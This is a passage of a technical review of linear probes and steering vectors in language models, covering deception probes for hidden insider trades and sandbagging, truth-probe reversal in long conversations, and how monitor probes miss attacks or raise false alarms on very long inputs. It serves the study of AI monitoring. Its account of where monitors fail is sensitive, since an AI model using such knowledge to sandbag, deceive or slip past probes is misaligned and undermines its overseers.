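| A | (1, 2, 0) | 84% | 99% |
| B | (1, 0, 2) | 84% | 67% |
| C | (1, −2, 0) | 84% | 9% |

In A, the readout along (1, 2, 0) averages 5 or −5 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the classes barely overlap. In B, the second number is pure noise, so the average shrinks to 1 or −1 while the standard deviation stays at about 2.2. In C, the average is −3 when the concept is present, so the probe is usually wrong.

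Averaging directions over many settings shrinks the parts specific to each setting. If each of these parts has length 2 and is at right angles to all the others, a direction fitted in one setting is 67% accurate in a new one. An average over four settings reaches 76%, and an average over 16 reaches 81%. This may be why the truth probe trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

The accuracies are the same whether the second number in A reflects a property that merely accompanies the concept there, such as sentence length, or is part of how the model represents the concept in that setting.

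### Fitting both parts at once

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, try to separate the two parts with a method called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). Its input is a set of activations, each with a yes-or-no label for the concept and a label z for its setting, or "environment". CARE fits one shared vector w₀ and, for each environment, a residual r_z at right angles to w₀. All these vectors have length 1, and the score of an activation h is

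w₀·h + r_z·h + b.

As in logistic regression, the score gives a probability that the concept is present, and CARE adjusts all the vectors together to reduce the prediction error within each environment. One optional term requires each residual to predict the label by itself, and another penalises w₀ if its errors are larger in some environments than in others. After fitting, one can use w₀ alone, without knowing the environment, or add that environment's residual.

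For subject-verb agreement, the concept was whether a subject is singular or plural, and the environments were simple phrases ("The grandfather") and phrases with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of plural ones had relative clauses. For prompt harmfulness, 95% of the harmless training prompts were direct requests, and 95% of the harmful ones used disguises such as role-play. The test data kept, removed or reversed this correlation, so a probe that detected only the environment would score 95%, 50% and 5%, respectively.

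| Task and model | Correlation in test data | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, w₀ alone | CARE, w₀ and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Same | 93% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| | None | 50% | 57% | 91% | 92% |
| | Reversed | 6% | 19% | 85% | 86% |
| Subject-verb, Ministral-3B | Same | 93% | 93% | 99% | 93% |
| | None | 50% | 51% | 90% | 50% |
| | Reversed | 6% | 7% | 79% | 6% |
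| Harmful prompts, Gemma-2B | Same | 95% | 95% | 91% | 97% |
| | None | 69% | 71% | 87% | 70% |
| | Reversed | 44% | 47% | 82% | 43% |

On subject-verb agreement, the difference of means captured almost nothing except the type of phrase, and the shared vector did far better. The shared vector did less well on harmful prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, where it reached 52% on reversed data at layer 15, compared with 37% for logistic regression. On WildGuard, a separate collection of safe and unsafe prompts, it scored 80% in Gemma-2B, 13 points above the best alternative, but its lead in Qwen was only about 3 points.

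Adding the residual ruined the probe in Ministral. A likely reason is that CARE uses a single constant b for all environments, so a residual can raise the score of every phrase with a relative clause and lower the score of every simple one. The residual then encodes how common plurals were in each environment during training, which is useless once that correlation changes. The residuals were more useful for steering. In most settings, steering along both w₀ and the residual changed the model's preferred continuation more than steering along w₀ alone.

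CARE works about as well on this task when its environment labels are uninformative. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped half of the environment labels within every combination of concept and environment, so that the labels carried no information about the type of phrase. On reversed data, the shared vector scored 88% in GPT-2 and 75% in Ministral, compared with 84% and 78% with correct labels. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that knowing the environments can't explain CARE's advantage over logistic regression on this task. The advantage must come from something else in the method, perhaps the fixed length of its vectors.

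### Choosing a subspace for deception probes

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to discard the dataset-specific part before fitting the probe. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for honest and deceptive replies in role-playing scenarios and found the 100 principal components along which these activations varied most. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. A probe restricted to a few components can't use information along the others.

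The probes then had to detect deception in three new situations. In two of them, the model plays a trader and either hides an insider trade in a report or denies it when questioned. The third is sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on a test.

| Probe | Hiding the trade (AUROC) | Denying the trade (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to role-playing, all activations | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
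| Fitted to the new situation, 100 components | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The second row shows that the 100 components contain enough information to detect deception in every situation, so the role-playing probe fails because it weights them badly.

To find better components, Yoo and Skapars added them one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled examples of the new situation. They always fitted the weights to the role-playing examples. The AUROC rose to 0.93 for hiding the trade with about 15 components, and to 0.83 for sandbagging with about 14. Choosing the same number of components by highest variance did much worse on both. So did choosing the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily, which transferred no better than the original probe.

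These scores come from held-out examples, but choosing components with labels from the new situation is still a form of training on it. The scores show that each situation has suitable components, but not that the same set works for all of them. Only five components were selected for more than one situation, which is weak support for a single subspace of deception.

A selection that needs no labels from the new situation would be more useful. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the top rating in two runs reached 0.88 for hiding the trade, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided selection, but only 0.66 for sandbagging, closing 25% of the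 gap. The result is promising, but it comes from one layer of one model and one training set.

### Kinds of harm

Harmfulness covers many subjects, so it is a natural concept to examine for shared and specific parts. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi studied seven kinds of harmful prompt in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. For each kind, they subtracted the mean activation for ordinary instructions from the mean for 1,000 harmful prompts.

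The seven directions were related but distinct. The directions for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were close together, those for hate speech and discrimination were further away, and the one for privacy violation was furthest. This pattern changed most in early training and then stayed broadly stable. However, the privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction when the model learned to follow instructions.

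Part of this pattern appeared before training, when the network's weights were random and it could not have represented harm. The directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts very well then. The two kinds of prompts came from different datasets, so a direction could separate them by vocabulary. When Pace and colleagues had the test prompts rewritten in different words, the AUROC in early training fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stayed near 1 for violence and privacy. On test sets where each harmless prompt kept the structure of a harmful one, the network performed near chance before training and improved with training.

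The model therefore learns something about harm, but the angles between the directions are hard to interpret. Every direction includes the difference between the two datasets, which makes the directions look more alike, and its own topic, which makes them look less alike. A model could treat privacy violations and violence as harmful in exactly the same way and still have different directions for them.

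In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by pairing prompts on nearly the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes. They subtracted the component along a general harm direction from each of 11 category directions, then added the remainder to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm.

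The leftover directions for hate and for adult content made the models much more likely to answer that it could, while several others had almost no effect. The categories ranked similarly in all three models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). So the specific part sometimes represents harmfulness and sometimes little more than the topic.

They also found that adding most of these leftovers at one layer moved later activations towards the general harm direction more than adding random directions did. So a right angle between two vectors at one layer doesn't show that the model treats them independently. The same limit applies to CARE, which puts its shared and specific parts at right angles.

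### Relations in new formats and languages

The shared part of a concept does not necessarily drive the model's behavior. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared two kinds of vector for relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and cause. They showed four models a few examples of a relation in one of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions in English.

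Function vectors and concept vectors are both sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The heads for a function vector are those with the largest causal effect. To find a head's effect, researchers run the model on a prompt with scrambled examples, replace that head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The heads for a concept vector are those whose outputs are most similar between prompts that share a relation, whatever the prompts' format. The two sets of heads barely overlap. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 50 of each had one head in common.

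Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular across formats. Function vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when the type of format was the same. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation.

For the steering test, each prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with a word to complete. The aim was to make the model give the English antonym. After "salty", Llama-3.1-70B originally gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. Adding the antonym vectors produced these changes, in percentage points:

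| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector carried over the language as well as the relation. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly carried over the format, since the answers in those prompts began with a bracket.

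Across relations and models, function vectors usually steered more strongly when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Some of that consistency results from the selection method, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads using prompts in all three formats. Testing on a format left out of the selection would be stricter. Concept vectors also had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but not to introduce one. These models do appear to have a shared representation of "antonym", but other components are mostly responsible for producing antonyms.

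### What a poor shared direction means

When a direction fails in a new setting, the probe may be badly fitted, the name may cover several concepts, or the concept may need several dimensions.

The best evidence that a probe was badly fitted is another single direction that works in settings left out when that direction was trained. CARE's shared vector did this on WildGuard in Gemma-2B, and changing the layer was enough to fix the truth probes that Poulis and colleagues tested on negated statements. But the left-out settings must differ from the training settings in more than topic. In *Rift* (2026), lie probes scored perfectly in all six transfers between geography, science and history, possibly because the lies in every subject followed the same template.

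If one concept can be changed without changing another, that is evidence that the two are separate. Harmfulness and refusal are an example, though people looking for a safety direction often treat them as the same thing. *HARC* (2026) extracts harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later token, after the instruction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Steering gives stronger evidence than the cosine that they are separate. In Qwen2.5-7B, Park, Jeong and colleagues found that the leftover direction for hate raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. The leftover direction for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5 points but caused refusals 7% of the time.

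Directions for the same behavior sometimes differ mainly in style. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work in which directions for 11 categories of refusal were about equally effective at making models refuse, but differed mainly in how the models phrased the refusal. The directions share an effect on whether the model refuses, and the parts specific to each category seem to represent style.

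Karlekar and colleagues propose testing whether the specific parts matter by giving each example the residual from the wrong environment and measuring how far accuracy falls. On GPT-2 activations with artificial concepts added, accuracy hardly changed when the concept had one direction everywhere, and fell sharply when the environments had conflicting directions. In the conflicting case, logistic regression scored 54% and the best version of CARE scored 96% with the correct residuals. A large fall shows only that the residuals carry information about the label. That information could come from a second concept or, as probably happened in Ministral, from how often the label occurs in each environment. An earlier abstract, *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*, therefore claims too much when it says that a fitted CARE model can be used to tell whether a concept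 is unified or needs several directions.

A concept with only one direction can still be decoded from several perpendicular directions, so counting them doesn't settle the concept's dimension either. Ying and colleagues fitted a truth probe to all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until they had five perpendicular directions that each worked well across the domains. The earlier example, where truth shifts activations by (4, 2) and formality varies a little, shows how a single direction can produce more than one working probe. Logistic regression finds (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves the second number, which still separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.94. Removing (4, 2) instead leaves nothing that separates them.

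Evidence that some concepts need more than one dimension has to come from concepts with more than two values, because a yes-or-no concept has only two average activations within one setting, and two points always lie on a line. With seven values, such as the days of the week, the averages may not lie on a line. If they don't, one can test whether the space they occupy splits into simpler features.

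## How a direction's meaning changes during a conversation

The truth directions described so far failed when researchers applied them to new datasets. A direction can also fail partway through a single input, because the activation at each token depends on all the tokens before it. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) fitted a truth probe to simple factual questions and then applied it at successive points in long conversations. In one conversation, the model promoted the power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian spiritual traditions. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, though it still ranked answers about general facts correctly.

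### Measuring the margin

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. To take a measurement, Lampinen and colleagues added a yes-or-no question to the conversation as the user's message, added "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the activation at the answer token. They did this with both answers to every question. The probe, a logistic regression, turns each activation h into a factuality score ℓ = w·h + b. For N questions, the margin is

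m = (1/N) Σ [ℓ(correct answer) − ℓ(incorrect answer)].

The margin is positive when correct answers score higher on average and negative when the probe is reversed. "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions in each set, and this balance matters because the activation at the answer token also reflects which word it is. Suppose a set contains two questions, "Can a doctor photograph a chakra?" (no) and "Is medical evidence for chakras lacking?" (yes), with these scores:

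| Probe | First question, "no" (correct) | First question, "yes" | Second question, "yes" (correct) | Second question, "no" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, no conversation | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Truth probe, after the conversation | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Detector of the word "yes" | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The detector of "yes" has a margin of −6 on the first question and 6 on the second, which cancel. The constant b also cancels, and so does any shift that affects both answers equally, such as the average drop of 1 in the second row. Lampinen and colleagues saw a mild shift of this kind towards "non-factual" in one conversation.

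For ordinary questions, the correct answer is usually also the answer the model would give, so a probe could learn to detect either property. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues wrote a prompt in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In one of the model's scripted replies, it says that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. After a few exchanges, a probe fitted only to ordinary questions classified incorrect answers as correct and correct answers as incorrect. They therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual correctness, to the training data, so that the direction had to separate correct from incorrect answers in both settings. The main results come from this second probe, though the first behaved similarly in the long conversations.

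### Which answers reversed

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two finished scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them, though it had written neither. One was a published exchange with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, a model moved from describing chakras to calling itself a god.

In both cases the margin for general facts stayed positive, while the margin for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where the probe first worked reliably, and persisted in later layers. The chakra questions are the cleaner test because people disagree much less about their correct answers than about the answers to questions about machine consciousness.

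The margin measures activations after an answer that the researchers supplied. Separately, they recorded how often Gemma's own answers were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
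| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. A model that was merely confused would have scored about 50%, but Gemma gave the wrong answer every time, as the character it was playing would have. Accuracy and margin fell together here, but they don't always change together. Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user said the model was under evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved much of the way back, though not above zero. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

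Live conversations had much the same effect as replayed ones. When the researchers sent Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation, with small changes to fit its replies, the topic questions reversed again. So the reversal occurs whether or not Gemma wrote the claims itself.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Explicit fiction changed the margin far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model appeared to write at the user's request, had almost no effect. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had somewhat more.

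The 12B version of Gemma 3 also showed the reversal, though more weakly, and the 4B version changed little. The 4B model may be worse at using long contexts, so this is only weak evidence that the problem grows with model size. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the ordinary probes for factuality and ethics both reversed on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues could not test Qwen3 14B on consciousness, because it answered only 52% of those questions correctly even without a conversation.

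They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without human labels by looking for consistent scores on opposite answers, but this didn't help. Outside a conversation, the directions from 70 of 100 runs classified at least 90% of new general questions correctly. After a long conversation, those directions were usually no better than chance on topic questions, and often worse than chance even on general facts.

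### Belief, role or a misnamed probe

One explanation is that the conversation changed what the model believes. If so, the new belief should persist when the speaker changes, and the model should defend it and reason from it. The swings during the two-sided argument are strong evidence against this explanation, as is the partial recovery after a single exchange. Some dependence on context is reasonable, however. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that truth probes respond to earlier sentences that support or contradict a claim, as they should if the model is drawing inferences from the text. But the probes also responded to context that should have made no difference.

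Lampinen and colleagues favour a second explanation, in which the direction represents what the model's current role would assert. This explanation correctly predicts that the readout follows the speaker in an argument, that replayed and live conversations have similar effects, and that a story told by a narrator affects the readout less than a part the model plays itself. Models also seem to move away from their usual role in long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work that found an "Assistant Axis" in activation space, along which models drift during long conversations, particularly those involving vulnerable users or reflection on the model itself.

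A model might do this because earlier falsehoods help predict later ones, as in the artificial text of Ravfogel and colleagues. But if that were the only mechanism, a conversation full of falsehoods should affect every question. Questions about general facts were not affected, so Gemma must be tracking something narrower, such as a speaker who is wrong about chakras but right about geography.

The results in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) are hard to reconcile with the role explanation. The paper had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin and measured truth readouts for claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". When prompted, the model adopted the character's identity in every test answer, but the readouts for these claims stayed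 close to those for falsehoods the character would have rejected. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the readouts by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave much more broadly. Emergent misalignment raised the readouts for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. When the user replied that many experts disagreed, the misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time, while the model fine-tuned on a historical character defended the character's claims 14% of the time. Challenging the model this way after the chakra conversation would test for a change of belief more directly than the margin does.

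The contrast may come from what the model has already said in its role. In the chakra conversation, the model had already asserted the claims that the questions test. The prompts for historical characters described who the character was, and the example dialogues that Sturgeon and colleagues tried covered biographical details. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found that describing what the character believes isn't enough either, since Qwen3-32B did not adopt a false belief when the context merely attributed it to "Qwen3". Fine-tuning on documents that made the same attribution had a moderate effect for harmless beliefs and a much smaller one for harmful beliefs. This account would also explain why stories had so little effect, but it remains a guess because the experiments also differ in model and topic.

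The third explanation is that the probe learned something that merely coincided with factuality in the training data, and the conversation then separated the two. In that case, a better probe should still find the correct answer in the same activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this in a game in which a model had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. In exchanges with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always identical, so a probe fitted only to those exchanges can't tell them apart. At the last layer of a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on exchanges with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of exchange scored 1.000 on the same activations. However, the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may have found a copy of the input rather than anything like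 a judgement.

Jayabahu also showed that refitting a probe in each context can create an apparent reversal. Across 14 versions of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, refitted probes scored from 0.08 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe never fell below 0.875. Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe fixed throughout each conversation, so refitting can't explain their result.

The opposite-day examples rule out the simplest version of the third explanation, that the probe just detects which answer the model would give. But in these examples, truth and the model's answers differ only because the model was explicitly told to reverse everything. They don't cover other cases, such as a character who sincerely believes in chakras.

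### Probes for a model in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to that case. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The characters' answers were false and the assistant's were true. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a second test, both answers followed the character's prompt.

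A third test examined whether probes confuse truth with obedience. The prompt demanded an answer in square brackets, for example, and the two answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for several probes on Gemma 3 27B:

| Data used to fit the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
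|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| True and false statements in a chat, some negated | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| True and false statements, plus answers that obey or defy an order to be wrong | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

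The first probe looks excellent when the two answers come from different prompts, but when they share a prompt, it mostly ranks the character's falsehoods above the truth. The last row shows the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include prompts such as an instruction to always answer "No", each followed by both possible answers. The researchers labelled each answer by whether it was factually true. In Llama-3.3-70B, they confirmed that adding these examples made the probe robust.

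So the model in which Lampinen and colleagues saw the reversal still represents the truth in a linearly readable form while it plays a character, at least in short exchanges. This seems to conflict with the opposite-day control, which also trained the probe to ignore an instruction to answer incorrectly but didn't prevent the reversal. The length of the conversation may explain the difference, since von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line description of the character and a single question. They also read the activation at the end of a full-sentence reply instead of at a "Yes" or "No". An obvious next experiment is to fit their probe and then apply it throughout the chakra conversation. The probe might still fail for some roles, since its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.69 in Gemma 3.

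Ordinary follow-up questions can also change the meaning of a readout. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then kept the probe fixed while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readout rose when a wrong answer became correct and fell when a correct one became wrong, as a truth probe's should. But it also rose when the user asked again and the model repeated its wrong answer, which happened for 79 of 80 questions. Tran concludes that the readout tracks how firmly the model holds an answer. Evidence from other models is limited. Results from Llama-3-8B supported the pattern after some cleaning of its answers, but four other models did not show it on questions not used to fit the probe.

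The second and third explanations overlap. If the probe tracks what the model's current role would assert, it never measured factuality, even though it agreed with the facts whenever the role was a truthful assistant. The explanations differ on whether the model also keeps a representation of the truth that doesn't depend on its role. Results from short exchanges suggest that it does. For long conversations the question is still open, and the role explanation best fits the reversal.

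### Steering after the conversation

The effect of a steering vector can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that predicted, at the token before the answer, whether the answer would be "yes", and added it to the activations. Outside a conversation, this pushed Gemma towards "yes" on the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it pushed Gemma towards "no". On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation, so a steering vector that works in one long context may not work in another.

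The vector is the same in both cases, so the change has to come from how later layers use it. Suppose they compute a score for "yes" equal to c(v·h), where c is 1 outside the conversation and −1 after it. Adding αv to h changes the score by cα|v|², so a positive α raises the score outside the conversation and lowers it after.

False context doesn't always change a direction's meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B false sentences before a factual statement, then steered the model along the difference-of-means truth direction. Steering tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, with or without the false sentences.

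Lampinen and colleagues draw only cautious conclusions from the steering experiment. Their main readouts come from the answer token, after the model has answered, so they can't have caused the answer. The steering direction comes from an earlier token, where activations have a different function. Asking the test question might itself change the model's role, and the experiments don't identify the mechanism that reverses the readout. They also cover only a few conversations and a narrow set of concepts.

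### Tools that treat every token alike

The same problem affects sparse autoencoder features. Researchers usually name a feature from examples and assume that the name applies at every point in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard training objective also treats tokens as independent. This objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the features active at one token carry no information about those active at the next, and that the number of active features stays about the same throughout the text.

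Language model activations violate both assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe them grew steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part that an attention layer predicts from earlier activations and a remainder that carries new information. They train an ordinary sparse autoencoder only on the remainder.

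In 1,000 chat conversations with Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time, while the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders fluctuated much more. The predictable part is therefore a natural place to look for a slowly changing role. However, the analysis used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, which often contained a single exchange, and it did not examine truth. It shows that context accounts for much of an activation, but not that any particular feature changes its meaning.

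### Why a change of sign is not a circle

A readout can go from positive to negative over a conversation whether the activations move along a line or round a semicircle, because it is a projection onto one direction. Let d be the activation for the correct answer minus the activation for the incorrect one, and let the margin for a question be w·d, with w = (1, 0). The margin goes from 1 to 0 to −1 whether d moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) in a straight line through (0, 0) or along a semicircle through (0, 1). The activations near the point where the margin is zero would distinguish the two paths. The two answers have identical activations at that point if d follows the line, but if it follows the semicircle they are as far apart as they were at the start, and a new probe could separate them perfectly.

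Two separate yes-or-no concepts can also produce the reversal. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let r be 1 when the model's role agrees with the facts and −1 when it doesn't. If the activation is (tr, t), a probe along (1, 0) works for a truthful role and reverses for an untruthful one, while a probe along (0, 1) works for both. The four possible activations are the corners of a square, so they lie on a circle, but no activations fall between them on that circle. Negation reversed Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes in much the same way.

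*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the vector from false to true completions of a statement with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers. In three of the models, they diverged again in later layers on some datasets, including one whose passages contradicted what the model had learned in training. These angles are not enough to show that context moves the vector along a circle, because any two vectors that don't lie on one line define a plane and an angle within it, whatever path the activations take between them. Evidence for a circle would require many intermediate contexts whose vectors stay in the same plane and keep about the same length.

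## Detecting a concept in very long inputs

A linear probe gives each token its own score, w·h + b, so an input of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 scores. To detect whether the input contains a harmful request, a monitor must combine these scores into one number. A rule for combining them that works on short inputs can fail on long ones, even if the probe's direction works at every token.

### Dilution and false spikes

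Suppose a probe assigns a score of 5 to each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to every other token, and that a mean score above 0 counts as a detection. In a 40-token input the mean is 2, so the request is detected. In a 100,000-token input the mean is (20 × 5 − 99,980)/100,000 = −0.9988, so the request is missed. Without the request, the mean would be −1. Lowering the threshold is unlikely to help, because the average scores of harmless texts probably differ by much more than 0.0012.

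The maximum token score is 5 however long the input is, but a single harmless token that scores too high can cause a false positive. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 scores 6 by accident. A harmless 40-token input has a 0.4% chance of containing such a token, while a harmless 100,000-token input almost certainly contains at least one and contains about ten on average.

A compromise is to average the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The request fills a whole run, so it still scores 5. An isolated spike surrounded by scores of −1 gives (6 − 9)/10 = −0.3. Two spikes within ten tokens would cause a false alarm, but if spikes occur independently, that happens in only about 0.9% of harmless inputs of this length. Averaging over runs of 200 tokens instead would dilute the request's score to −0.4, and the detector would miss it.

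Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced another compromise, the exponential moving average, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. At each token, the new average is half the current score plus half the previous average, and the input's score is the highest value the average reaches. Because the latest token counts for half, a single spike to 6 when the previous average is −1 still raises the average to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5.

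| Input | Mean | Maximum | Exponential average | Ten-token means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, with the request | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens, with the request | −0.9988 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens, harmless, ten isolated spikes | −0.9993 | 6 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general formula for the risk of false alarms. If a monitor has n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% risk becomes 40.1% after ten chances. To keep the risk at 1% over a million independent tokens, the risk per token would have to be about one in 100 million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real risk can be anywhere between p and np.

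AUROC can hide this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. One of Gao's probes predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its data, with an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

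### A test on inputs of nearly a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes used activations from a layer halfway through the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,000 short prompts and a few conversations, and chose every threshold using short prompts.

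The long test inputs combined a short prompt with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Probe and combining rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
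| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean missed nearly every long attack, as the worked example predicts. The attention probe did little better, although it can learn to give relevant tokens more weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector y, then takes a weighted average of the token values v·y, with weights proportional to exp(q·y), where q and v are learned vectors. (The actual probe adds up several such averages.)

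Suppose the probe gives each token of the request 400 times the weight of any other token. In the 40-token input, the request has 99.8% of the total weight and the score is almost 5. In the 100,000-token input, the request has 7% of the weight and the score is −0.56. Enough irrelevant tokens will outweigh the relevant ones, however strongly the probe favours relevant tokens.

Taking a maximum instead eliminated the misses but flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs. A likely reason is that this version ignores the attention weights. During training, a harmless token could have a high value without causing an error if its weight was close to zero. Without the weights, that value can cause the whole input to be flagged.

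Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the fifth row for their further experiments. It computes the attention average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so text outside a window can't dilute that window's average. The probe did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much to train. Activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

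The false alarm rate grew more slowly with input length than the formula for independent chances predicts. With the exponential average, it rose from 1.01% on short inputs to 13.55% on long ones. Even if the short inputs had been 10,000 tokens long, the formula would predict a rate of about 60% over 900,000 tokens. False spikes therefore probably cluster in certain inputs, or are rarer in repository code than in users' prompts.

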